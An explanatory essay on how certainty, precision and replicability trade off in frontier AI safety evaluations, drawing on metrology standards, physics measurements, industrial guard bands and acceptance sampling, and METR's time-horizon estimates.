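# Certainty, precision and replicability in measuring the risk of AI models

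## What certainty, precision and replicability are, and why they compete

A frontier safety evaluation is a structured test of whether one of the most capable AI models can do something dangerous, or tends to. A team might ask the model to break into a practice computer network, or to explain how to make a pathogen, and count how often it succeeds or complies. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Many set a risk threshold in advance, a level of capability or harm at which they have committed to strengthening safeguards or halting. Governments also test models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, measures the capabilities and risks of leading models in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Companies that build on a model, and the people who use it, depend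 indirectly on these tests. They have most reason to fear a false negative, a finding that a model is below a threshold when it is above it.

Measurement of AI risk is a young field. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a CAISI post by Keller, Steed and Bergman, reports that many evaluations do not specify exactly what was measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Some published results have no error bars. A good result would be certain (very likely to be true), precise (narrow enough to act on) and replicable (another team would get the same result). A team with a fixed budget usually has to give up some of one to get more of another.

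### The terms

An item is one question or task in a test, and a trial is one attempt by the model at one item. The harness is the software, prompts, tools and settings the team uses to run the model.

Certainty is how strongly the evidence backs a claim. Statisticians usually express it as a confidence level, such as 95%. Precision is how narrow the stated range of values is. A range of 1% to 3% is more precise than a range of 0% to 10%, even if the true rate falls outside the narrower range.

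Metrologists, who study measurement itself, use "precision" a little differently. Their standard reference, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines *measurement precision* as the closeness of agreement between values from repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. Readings that scatter less support a narrower range. Precision in either sense is different from accuracy, which is closeness to the true value, though people sometimes use the two words interchangeably. AI researchers often don't address precision at all. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) points out that papers commonly compare two systems on a benchmark without reporting whether the benchmark can detect a difference as small as the one between them.

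Repeatability is agreement between results when the same team repeats the same test with the same setup. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* similarly defines *measurement repeatability* as precision under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, which means the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place, over a short time. Replicability is agreement between results when another team measures the same thing with its own setup. The VIM calls this *measurement reproducibility* and defines it as precision across different places, operators and measuring systems. It asks that a specification list, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not. National standards bodies had until July 2026 to vote on ISO/IEC's draft fourth edition of the VIM, which keeps all of these entries.

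Seven weighings of one torc, an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, show the difference. Belz (2021) collected them in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*. In 2021 one member of staff weighed the torc twice on pocket scales and got 87.47 and 87.37 grams, then twice on bench scales and got 88.1 grams both times. The bench readings matched to the last digit shown but were more than 0.6 grams above the pocket readings. More weighings on the bench scales alone would not have revealed this gap. An older museum record gives 92 grams, and most of that difference probably comes from a conservation treatment in 1991 that removed dirt and corrosion. Evaluators also risk measuring a changed object when a developer updates a model between two tests.

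Different fields swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability", and Belz lists some of the conflicting uses. For the Association for Computing Machinery, a second team reproduces a result by using some of the first team's materials and replicates it by using none of them. Drummond reserves "replicability" for re-running an experiment in exactly the same way, which is close to the opposite. Chemists also call the VIM's reproducibility "between-laboratory precision", a plainer term listed in the IUPAC Gold Book under *measurement reproducibility*. Asking who ran the test again and what they changed is safer than relying on the label.

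Validity is whether a test measures the thing that the claim is about. Keller and colleagues give the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on the share of maths problems a model answered correctly. The nearest metrological term is JCGM's *validation*, which is about whether requirements are adequate for an intended use. For example, a laboratory with a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water may validate it for human serum as well. An AI evaluation can lack validity because its estimand, the exact quantity that the team sets out to estimate, is not the quantity the decision depends on. It can also lack validity because of weak elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. If a team prompts badly, the score reflects the prompting rather than the most the model can do, and more trials make the score more precise without correcting this error.

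### Confidence levels and degrees of belief

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that, over many repetitions, produces ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. The 95% describes the procedure. Once a team has computed a particular range, the true value is either in it or not, and a statistician who uses the term strictly assigns no probability to either case.

A person's degree of belief is a separate quantity and can draw on anything the person knows. For example, two evaluators might look at the same interval, 1% to 3%, for a model's rate of harmful answers. One remembers that the two previous versions gave harmful answers about 8% of the time and that the developer reported no change in the training, so she may reasonably doubt that the true rate is under 3%. Her colleague never saw the earlier results and doesn't have that reason for doubt.

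Metrologists have not kept the two ideas apart very well. JCGM defines a coverage interval as one that contains the true value with a stated probability, "based on the information available", which sounds much like belief, and advises against calling it a confidence interval. But the profession's main handbook, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, calls that probability the "level of confidence", as JCGM acknowledges in a note to its definition of *coverage probability*. In *An Interpretation of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, Kacker (2000) complained that the handbook ambiguously mixes frequentist statistics, which treats probability as a long-run frequency, with Bayesian statistics, which treats it as a degree of belief. So when a developer writes "we are 95% confident", it's worth checking whether the number comes from a computation or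 a judgement.

### Duhem's seesaw

People noticed the conflict between certainty and precision long before anyone tested AI models, and it doesn't take statistics to see it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in his 1906 book on physical theory, wrote of "a sort of teeter-totter of balance between precision and certainty", in which one rises only as the other falls. He was comparing the laws of physics, which are detailed and always open to revision, with the rough and safe generalisations of common sense. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Asking for More Than Truth*, quotes the remark and turns it into an inequality:

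s × d ≤ constant

Here, s is the security of a claim and d is its definiteness. Rescher's example is a tree that looks about 25 feet tall. An observer is quite sure that its height is 25 ± 5 feet, virtually certain that it is 25 ± 10 feet, and completely sure that it is between 1 inch and 100 yards. The last claim is true but too vague to be useful. An evaluator can be equally sure that a model's rate of harmful answers is between 0 and 100%, but that claim is also too vague to be useful.

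Rescher suggests measuring security by probability but gives no unit for definiteness, so the inequality is more an illustration than a testable law. It also holds only while the evidence stays the same. An observer who uses a surveyor's instrument gets a range that is both narrower and more secure. Evaluators can do the same by running more trials or by getting better evidence from each one, for example with a more accurate grader.

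A recent conjecture about AI has the same shape and a different subject. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes that every sufficiently expressive AI system M obeys

C(M) · S(M) ≤ k

C(M), the system's certainty, is one minus its error probability on the input where it does worst. S(M), its scope, is the Kolmogorov complexity of its inputs plus that of its outputs, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that could generate them. A calculator for single digits can be perfect because it does so little, while a language model that accepts almost any text must sometimes err. Floridi offers no proof and suspects that the claim will turn out to be an empirical regularity. The units also look wrong, because he sets k below 1, but complexity in bits is far above 1 for any useful system. As written, the inequality would rule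 out high certainty even for Coq, the proof-checking program he gives as an example of it. Even if the conjecture holds, it limits how reliable a system can be, not how well evaluators can measure it. They may know a model's average error rate to a tenth of a percentage point even if the model has enormous scope and errs often.

### The trade in numbers

For a simple test, the trade-off can be written as a formula. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each trial, and a harmful answer scores 1 and any other answer 0. The average score is then p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p). Over n independent trials, the variances add up to np(1−p). The share of harmful answers is the total score divided by n, so its variance is np(1−p)/n², or p(1−p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical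 distance between the observed share and p.

When n is large, the observed share follows a normal curve closely enough that about 95% of outcomes fall within 1.96 standard errors of p, and 99% within 2.576. Writing z for that multiplier, the interval reaches this far on either side of the observed share:

half-width = z · √(p(1−p)/n)

The team doesn't know p and puts the observed share in its place.

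If a team runs 600 trials and gets 12 harmful answers, the share is 2%, with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 600), or 0.57 percentage points. The result is 2% ± 1.1 points at 95% confidence and 2% ± 1.5 points at 99%. With the same data, the extra certainty makes the interval about a third wider.

| Confidence level | z | Range from 12 harmful answers in 600 trials | Trials needed to keep the range at ± 1.12 points |
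|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 1.00 | 1.4% to 2.6% | 156 |
| 90% | 1.645 | 1.1% to 2.9% | 423 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 0.9% to 3.1% | 600 |
| 99% | 2.576 | 0.5% to 3.5% | 1,036 |
| 99.7% | 3.00 | 0.3% to 3.7% | 1,406 |

A team that wants 99% confidence without a wider range therefore needs about 1,036 trials, 73% more than it had. Greater precision requires even more trials, because the width of the range shrinks only with the square root of n. Halving the width takes 2,400 trials at 95% confidence and about 4,150 at 99%.

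The formula also gives a value for Rescher's constant, the product of security and definiteness, if security is the confidence level and definiteness is one divided by the half-width. At any given confidence level, this product grows with √n, so quadrupling the number of trials doubles it. The product is not quite constant at a fixed n either. In the 600-trial example, it falls from 0.85 at 95% confidence to 0.67 at 99%, so at high confidence levels an evaluator loses precision faster than Rescher's curve implies.

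These calculations, like any confidence level attached to an interval, depend on assumptions about the distribution of results. With only 12 harmful answers, the normal curve is a rough approximation, and exact intervals, which don't use it, are slightly asymmetric. The trials also have to be independent. If many of them are rewordings of the same request, the effective sample size must replace n. This is the number of independent trials that would give as much information as the related ones.

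### Replicability as a third claim on the budget

The half-width covers only the variation that the test sampled, which in the example is chance differences from one trial to the next. Anything the team kept the same through all 600 trials, such as the wording of the instructions, the available tools, the grader and the cap on answer length, does not add to the scatter and so does not widen the interval. If one of these pushes the rate up or down, the result is a systematic error. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) explains that repeating a measurement does not shrink this kind of error. If the team ran 60,000 trials through the same harness, it could report ± 0.11 points around a figure that is off by three points.

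Suppose a second team tests the same model with its own instructions and grader and finds 30 harmful answers in 600. Its 95% interval runs from 3.3% to 6.7%, while the first team's runs from 0.9% to 3.1%. The intervals don't overlap, yet both teams may have run their tests carefully and done the arithmetic correctly.

Such gaps occur in practice. Belz compared eight measurements, made by five teams, of a classifier that grades essays by language learners. The original paper reported a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, of 0.726, and the eight values ranged from 0.680 to 0.732. One researcher ran the original code, with the same random seed and test data, in two computing environments. He got 0.680 on his own machine and 0.722 in a Docker container, a packaged software environment. Belz remarks that in many parts of language research, a difference of about that size would count as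 an impressive improvement. The classifier dates from 2018 and is tiny by present standards, so the spread in its scores can't be used to estimate the spread for a frontier model. But a harness for a frontier model has far more settings on which two teams can differ.

A team can learn about such differences only by varying the setup, which takes money from the same budget. At a true rate of 2%, running all 600 trials through one harness gives the rate there to within 1.1 points. Running 100 trials through each of six harnesses gives about two harmful answers per harness and a half-width of 2.7 points for each one, and the team also has to spend engineering time on five more harnesses. The best split depends on how the variance between harnesses compares with the variance within them. If the harnesses give different rates, a range meant to hold for other teams' setups has to be wider than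 ± 1.1 points, so the team gives up some precision to gain replicability. It can keep the narrow range by limiting the claim to its own harness, but then another team can check the claim only by using that harness.

A vaguer claim is also easier to replicate. The two teams that found 2% and 5% would both accept that the rate is under 10%. That agreement is enough to act on if the risk threshold is 10%, but if the threshold is 4%, the first team would clear the model and the second would not. Laboratories allow for uncertainty by keeping a margin, called a guard band, between a measured value and a limit. A guard band would prevent these conflicting decisions only if it were wide enough to cover the difference between harnesses.

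## How laboratory science and industry settle the conflict

A physicist measuring a constant of nature wants an estimate that other people can build on, while a factory inspector has to decide whether to ship a part and wants to be wrong no more often than the company can accept. Both have limited money to spend on certainty, precision and replicability, and they divide it differently among the three.

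Metrologists use separate guides for stating uncertainty and for making decisions based on it. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), published in its current form as JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), explains how to calculate and state the uncertainty of a result. It does not cover how to use that uncertainty, for instance to decide whether a course of action is safe. A later guide, JCGM 106, covers decisions.

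### The uncertainty budget

The GUM grew out of a survey that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures sent to 32 national metrology laboratories in the late 1970s. By early 1979, 21 had replied. Nearly all wanted a common way to express uncertainty, but they didn't agree on what it should be. Experts from 11 national laboratories then met and settled on the approach that the GUM sets out in detail.

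A team first defines the quantity it wants to measure, in as much detail as the required accuracy demands. For example, someone who measures a metre-long steel bar to the nearest micrometre has to state the temperature and air pressure, because the bar's length depends on them. Someone who measures it to the nearest millimetre can leave both out. Similarly, an AI evaluator who reports a model's rate of harmful answers to the nearest percentage point has to specify much more of the harness than one who reports it to the nearest 20 points.

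The team then lists every source of doubt it can think of and expresses each one as a standard uncertainty, which is a standard deviation. It can calculate some of these from the scatter of repeated readings. Others come from calibration certificates, makers' specifications or expert judgement. The GUM treats both kinds alike and, if the sources are independent, adds them as squares:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

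Piano gives an example of such an uncertainty budget for a length of 50 mm. The instrument's calibration is good to ± 0.03 mm at about 95% confidence, or two standard deviations, so its standard uncertainty is 0.015 mm. The display rounds by up to 0.005 mm in either direction, and an error equally likely to fall anywhere in that range has a standard deviation of 0.005/√3, or 0.0029 mm. Repeated readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.010 mm. The combined uncertainty is 0.018 mm. Doubling it gives 50.00 ± 0.036 mm, a range with roughly 95% coverage.

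The team can also use the uncertainty budget to decide which improvement to pay for. Calibration accounts for 68% of the variance and repeatability for 30%, so a better calibration would help more than averaging repeated readings. Averaging four readings instead of taking one would halve the repeatability term but reduce the combined uncertainty only from 0.018 to 0.016 mm.

An evaluator can use the same method to account for uncertainty that more trials don't reduce. In the earlier example of 12 harmful answers in 600 trials, the standard error was 0.57 percentage points. Suppose the team judges from experience that the choice of harness adds a standard uncertainty of 1 point. The combined standard uncertainty is √(0.57² + 1²), or 1.15 points, and the 95% range widens from ± 1.1 to ± 2.3 points. The wider range is more likely to include another team's result, but it rests partly on a guess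 about the harness's effect.

A stated uncertainty is useful to other scientists because they can enter it as one line in their own uncertainty budgets. The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) explicitly requires that the uncertainty of one result be directly usable in evaluating the uncertainty of the next. But a budget covers only the sources of error that somebody thought to list.

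### Five sigma

Convention, rather than budget, settles how certain a scientist has to be before announcing a discovery, and it differs between fields. Psychologists and medical researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, where p is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. Particle physicists ask for five sigma, a result at least five standard errors above what they would expect without the new particle. If the errors follow a normal curve, chance alone produces such a result about once in 3.5 million tries.

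That certainty requires more data. A two-sided p of 0.05 corresponds to 1.96 standard errors. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so a physicist needs about 6.5 times as much data to bring the same effect from 1.96 standard errors to 5.

Particle physicists have good reasons to require a stricter standard than 1 in 20. They look for new particles at many energies, and a 1-in-20 standard would produce a false discovery at about one in every 20 energies where no particle exists. They have also had false alarms from results well beyond that standard. In December 2015, the ATLAS and CMS teams, which run separate detectors at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, both reported more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of about 750 GeV. The excess in the ATLAS data was more than three sigma at that energy, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it.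 By August 2016, the excess had disappeared as the teams collected more data.

Five sigma protects only against chance, though. In September 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy reported a six-sigma result that neutrinos sent from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team later found a loose fibre-optic cable in its timing system. ICARUS, another experiment in the same underground laboratory, timed the neutrinos with its own equipment and found that they travelled at the speed of light. Timing more neutrinos with OPERA's faulty system would have raised the sigma level without correcting the error. Physicists accepted the Higgs boson in 2012 partly because two separate experiments, ATLAS and CMS, each reached about five sigma.

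### When careful measurements disagree

Measurements of the gravitational constant, G, which determines how strongly two masses attract each other, are a good example of precision without replicability. In 2010, Parks and Faller in Colorado published a value of 6.67234 ± 0.00014, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². In 2013, Quinn and colleagues at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris, published 6.67545 ± 0.00018. Each team claimed a standard uncertainty below 30 parts per million, but the results differ by about 470 parts per million, nearly 14 times their combined standard uncertainty.

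Different equipment is only part of the problem. In 2018, Li and colleagues in China measured G by two methods and got 6.674184 and 6.674484, each with an uncertainty of 0.000078. These are among the most precise values published, yet they differ by 2.7 times their combined uncertainty. Gravity between laboratory-sized objects is extremely weak, so tiny disturbances can affect the result, but nobody has found an error that explains the whole spread.

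CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for physical constants, still has to publish one value for the gravitational constant. It averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It then multiplies all the stated uncertainties by the same factor, chosen so that each result differs from the average by no more than about twice its enlarged uncertainty. For the 2018 value, the committee used 16 results and a factor of 3.9. The factor doesn't change the average, because the relative weights stay the same, but it increases the average's uncertainty from about 6 to 22 parts per million. The recommended value is (6.67430 ± 0.00015) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², and the committee kept it in its 2022 revision.

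CODATA gives up precision so that its range reflects how far laboratories disagree. It can do this only because many teams have measured G. The factor also covers only disagreement that appears in the existing results. If all 16 experiments shared an error in the same direction, their results would agree better than they should and the factor would be too small.

Such errors have been common. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared historical measurements and recommended values with better values from later work. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, much as people do in psychological experiments when they estimate a range for an uncertain quantity. For example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 ± 4 km/s for the speed of light in 1929 and 299,776 ± 4 km/s in 1941. The value now fixed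 by definition is 299,792.458 km/s, so his later recommendation was less accurate than his earlier one and was off by about four times its stated margin. One possible cause is that people look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted value.

In psychology, the problem is often whether an effect exists at all. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading journals, usually with the original materials. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. The average effect, as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The original estimate lay inside the repeat's 95% confidence interval in 47% of cases. If two studies are the same size and differ only by chance, this should happen about 83% of the time (not 95%, because both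 estimates contain error).

Journals prefer significant results, so the estimates they publish are likely to be too high even if every author does the arithmetic correctly. In their 2016 criticism of the project, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out that some repeats had changed the procedure or the kind of participant. A failed repeat therefore doesn't prove the original was wrong, but a reader who took the original confidence intervals at face value would have expected much closer agreement. AI developers who publish only some of their evaluations, or only the results from their best-looking harness, create the same kind of selection bias as journals do.

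### Checking the gauge

Before a factory's real measurements start, quality engineers run the equivalent of a replication, called a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study. Several operators measure the same parts several times, ideally without seeing the earlier readings. A common design has 10 parts, 3 operators and 3 repeats, for 90 readings. The scatter among one operator's readings of one part gives the repeatability, and the differences between operators give what engineers call reproducibility. This is much less demanding than reproducibility as the VIM defines it, because the operators use the same gauge and usually work in the same building.

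Suppose the tolerance for a bolt's diameter, meaning the permitted range, is 0.20 mm wide. One operator's repeated measurements have a standard deviation of 0.004 mm, and the operators differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.003 mm. The combined standard deviation is √(0.004² + 0.003²), or 0.005 mm. Engineers usually take six standard deviations as the full spread of the gauge, which here is 0.030 mm, or 15% of the tolerance.

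The usual rules of thumb come from the American car industry. A gauge is good enough if its variation is below 10% of the tolerance. Between 10% and 30%, it may be acceptable, depending on how much the measurement matters and what a better gauge would cost. Above 30%, it needs improvement. Some engineers compare the gauge's variation with the total variation among measured parts instead of with the tolerance. Because the percentages are ratios of standard deviations, a gauge at the 30% limit on this measure contributes only 9% of the total variance.

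Evaluators could copy this design, with test items in place of parts and harnesses in place of operators, to learn how much of the spread in scores comes from the harness. The 10% and 30% rules are harder to copy because they are meaningless until someone sets a tolerance.

### Guard bands

Even with a good gauge, an inspector can't be sure whether a part that measures close to a limit is within tolerance. JCGM 106, republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), explains how to decide whether to accept such a part. The simplest rule, simple acceptance, passes every part that measures within tolerance. If a part measures exactly at the limit, this decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

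An inspector can lower the risk of passing a bad part by accepting only parts that measure inside the limit by some margin, called a guard band. The default guard band in manufacturing was long 2u, twice the standard uncertainty. With that margin, a part measured at the edge of the accepted range has a 2.3% probability of being out of tolerance. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017) replaced that default with a required 95% probability that an accepted part conforms. *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules* (Shakarji and Phillips, 2015) had calculated, before the change was adopted, that it would in most cases shrink the guard band to 82.5% of its former width, or 1.65u. Manufacturers following the default can now accept more parts, with slightly less certainty that each one conforms.

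For example, a machined part might have a specified length of 50.00 ± 0.20 mm and be measured with the instrument from Piano's budget, with u = 0.018 mm. The guard band is 1.645 × 0.018, or 0.030 mm, so the supplier can accept parts that measure between 49.83 and 50.17 mm. Under the older rule, the guard band would be 0.036 mm and the upper acceptance limit 50.164 mm. The table gives the probabilities near the upper limit, assuming normally distributed errors and no other information about the part.

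| Measured length | Probability that the part is within tolerance | What the measurement establishes at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50.16 mm | 98.7% | Part conforms |
| 50.17 mm | 95.2% | Part conforms (but not under the older rule) |
| 50.18 mm | 86.7% | Neither |
| 50.20 mm | 50% | Neither |
| 50.22 mm | 13.3% | Neither |
| 50.24 mm | 1.3% | Part does not conform |

A supplier has to measure no more than 50.17 mm to show that a part is good, and a customer has to measure at least 50.23 mm to show that it is bad. Measurements between these values fall in what ISO calls the uncertainty zone and don't prove either claim. The standard advises suppliers and customers to agree in advance on how to resolve such cases. They could share the risk or pay for a better measurement. An instrument with half the uncertainty would halve both the guard band and the uncertainty zone.

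A guard band costs money because it rejects good parts. The OIML guide illustrates this with a machine that makes resistors, 10% of which are out of tolerance. The manufacturer adds a narrow guard band and tests every resistor. Out of 100, the test passes 83 good resistors and 1 bad one, and rejects 9 bad ones and 7 good ones. The share of bad resistors among those shipped falls from 10% to about 1%, but nearly half of the rejected resistors were good.

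The guide calls the probability of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk, and the probability of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. With the same instrument and production process, lowering one risk raises the other. The guide also calls accepting a bad item a "false positive", because passing is the positive outcome, whereas in AI safety the same mistake is a false negative.

Sometimes the guard band should go on the other side of the limit. The same guide considers a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue tickets only for measured speeds of about 107 km/h or more. They accept that some speeding drivers will escape, because they consider a wrongful penalty worse. Developers and regulators face the same choice at an AI risk threshold, but for them the worse error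 is to miss a model that exceeds it.

### Acceptance sampling

A factory may be unable to test every item, for example because the test destroys it. In acceptance sampling, an inspector takes n items at random from a lot and accepts the whole lot if no more than c of them are defective. If a share p of a large lot is defective, the probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c

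where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The supplier and customer agree on two quality levels. The producer's risk is the chance that the plan rejects a lot at the good level, often set near 5%. The consumer's risk is the chance that it accepts a lot at the bad level, often set near 10%.

Suppose a lot with 1% defective items is good and a lot with 5% is bad. An inspector who tests 132 items and allows up to 3 defects rejects the good lot 4.4% of the time and accepts the bad lot 9.9% of the time. Testing only 45 items and allowing no defects keeps the chance of accepting the bad lot (the consumer's risk) at 9.9%, but raises the chance of rejecting the good lot to 36%. The 87 extra tests therefore almost entirely benefit the producer.

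Neither plan measures the defect rate precisely. If the inspector finds 2 defects in 132 items, the lot passes, but the 95% interval for its defect rate runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%. A scientist would be unlikely to publish such an imprecise estimate, but the inspector can use it because the plan controls the error rates at the two defect levels that the parties care about. Between those levels, the result depends largely on chance. For example, a lot with 3% defective items passes 44% of the time. Sampling plans also become expensive when the acceptable failure rate is very low, and some rates are too low to test directly.

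### How the two approaches compare

| | Laboratory science | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the confidence level | The field, by convention, such as p below 0.05 or five sigma | Supplier and customer, a standards body or a regulator, ideally after weighing the cost of each error |
| What counts as precise enough | Enough to test a theory or improve on earlier values, so there is rarely a fixed stopping point | A spread that is small compared with the tolerance |
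| How people secure replicability | Other teams repeat the work, preferably with different equipment and methods | Calibration against shared standards, fixed procedures and accredited laboratories |

A factory calibrates its gauges against a reference, which is calibrated against a better reference, and so on up to a national standard. Metrologists call this chain traceability. Laboratories also agree on procedures, and accreditation bodies check that they have the equipment and skill to follow them. Some electrical testing laboratories also use what the OIML guide describes as the "accuracy method". They keep their instruments, room conditions, procedures and staff competence within set limits, then treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible without calculating it.

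Having laboratories follow the same standard procedure is inexpensive and makes their results agree, but this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between laboratories that use different procedures. If the standard procedure has a flaw, every accredited laboratory can reproduce the same wrong answer. Teams measuring the gravitational constant, G, used different methods and got results that differ by far more than their stated errors. The disagreement showed them that something was wrong, but it also left them without an agreed value.

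For AI safety, this suggests using fixed procedures to compare one model with another, and independent methods to check whether the procedures measure the right thing. Evaluators who use the same harness will get similar numbers sooner, but that agreement does not confirm that the numbers are right.

The contrast between science and industry isn't absolute. Many organisations both estimate and decide, so it is more useful to distinguish between those two tasks. Physicists make a decision when they announce a discovery, and CODATA makes one when it chooses how far to widen an uncertainty. Industry also does research. William Gosset developed the *t*-test, a standard method for drawing conclusions from small samples, while working for the Guinness brewery. The resistor manufacturer has to estimate how its machine behaves before it can calculate either risk. Calibration also depends on independent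 repetition, because national metrology institutes compare their standards with one another.

### What AI models lack

The industrial approach works because industry has specified tolerances, reference standards and stable products. JCGM 106 is written for items with a single measurable property that has essentially one true value, and it assumes that all known significant systematic errors have already been corrected. Unlike a bolt's diameter, a model's ability to help with a cyberattack meets these conditions poorly.

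The OIML guide describes the choice of tolerance limits as a business or policy decision, so metrologists can't supply them. Many AI risk thresholds are descriptions, such as substantial help to someone who wants to build a weapon, rather than values on a scale, so a developer also has to choose a metric before it can add a guard band. Users of AI have a similar problem with more ordinary risks. *Getting the Measure of AI*, a March 2026 post by Hoffmann, head of data science and AI at the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), reports that organisations are unsure how to evaluate AI or which metrics to choose. Its principles include judging a system by its purpose and the consequences of failure, and measuring real-world effects as well as the model. These would make tests more valid, but real-world effects are much harder to hold constant than the conditions of a bench test.

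The lack of a reference standard is probably the most serious gap. When engineers can't model every source of error in a coordinate measuring machine, they can measure a calibrated object that closely resembles the workpiece, as Piano describes. The difference between the reading and the known value gives the size of the machine's error for that task. AI evaluators have no model with a certified rate of harmful answers. As a partial substitute, they could train a model to have a hidden ability and see whether their test detects it. But the method works only if the reference resembles the object under test, and a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that developed in ordinary training.

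The reference answers in benchmarks are often uncertain. Welty and colleagues looked at a popular test of whether software can judge how similar two words are. Its reference values are the average ratings of 13 to 16 people. They also argue that changing the instructions to the raters creates a new instrument. By that logic, two evaluation harnesses are different instruments even if they contain the same questions, and nobody has calibrated one against the other.

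Uncalibrated software tests can disagree badly. *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation* (Dieste, Uyaguari and colleagues, 2021) scored programs by 37 professional programmers with two sets of automated tests. Both sets exercised nearly all of the code in a correct solution, so they looked equivalent. Yet scores for the same program could differ by as much as 60% in either direction. At one company, programmers scored 24 points lower on the first of two programming tasks than on the second with one set of tests, and 21 points higher with the other. The estimated effect of the programming method, which the experiment was designed to study, had the same sign with both sets. The programmers were human, but evaluators use similar automated tests to score code written by AI models, and a second set of tests is an inexpensive check.

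NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* notes that countries have had an infrastructure for physical measurement for more than a century but have not yet built the digital equivalent. NPL proposes to help with standard data sets, methods for calculating the uncertainty of AI outputs, and traceability for data and algorithms. It acknowledges that metrology institutes work slowly and have far less money and fewer staff than large technology companies. It also considers routine checking of AI algorithms against requirements to be probably outside their remit, so even with better standards, someone else would have to do that checking, as accredited laboratories do in manufacturing.

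AI models partly meet the third condition, a stable product. Developers change a model's instructions, tools and safeguards after release, and may replace the model itself, so a result can go out of date while the product's name stays the same. However, the files that hold a trained model's parameters don't wear out or expand in the heat, and a developer could give two laboratories exact copies, which is impossible with a bolt. If the laboratories' results then differed by more than chance would explain, they could rule out the model as the cause and examine their harnesses.

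## Choosing what to claim and which metric to use

Two laboratories with identical copies of a model can check each other's results only if they measure the same quantity. Some claims also need much more evidence than others. An evaluator should therefore write down the claim before choosing the test.

An estimated rate requires the most evidence. If a team claims that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests, the true rate could be higher or lower. To support the claim, the team needs a representative sample of such requests and a grader that is neither too strict nor too lenient.

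An upper bound, such as "less than 5%", is wrong only if the true rate is higher. The team can therefore accept a grader that flags too many answers, or requests that are unusually hard to refuse, because both raise the measured rate. When the bound is on what a model can do, the dangerous error is weak elicitation, which lowers the measured success rate.

Errors that affect two models equally may not change the measured difference between them. If a grader adds three points to each model's rate, the difference stays the same, but if it adds three points to only one, the team may report an improvement that never happened.

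To claim that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold, a team needs to know only which side of it the model is on. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a safety report in which OpenAI determined that Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol does not. A negative finding like the one about Sol is harder to support. One well-documented success can show that a model is able to do something, but to show that it isn't, a team has to rule out that better prompts or tools would have changed the result.

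### A coarser claim can be more certain

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimates of how capable they are. Its metric is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times their successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

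P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

In May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If that interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the same data support many claims with different degrees of confidence.

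| Claim about the 50% horizon | Approximate confidence |
|---|---|
| At least 4 hours | Over 99.9% |
| At least 8.5 hours | 97.5% |
| At least 12 hours | 89% |
| At least 16 hours | 74% |
| At least 24 hours | 41% |

A lower minimum makes a claim less precise but more likely to be true. The interval extends well below 16 hours, so the data don't support "at least 16 hours" at 95% confidence. The phrase makes more sense as a description of the test. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't say with any precision how far above 16 hours a model is.

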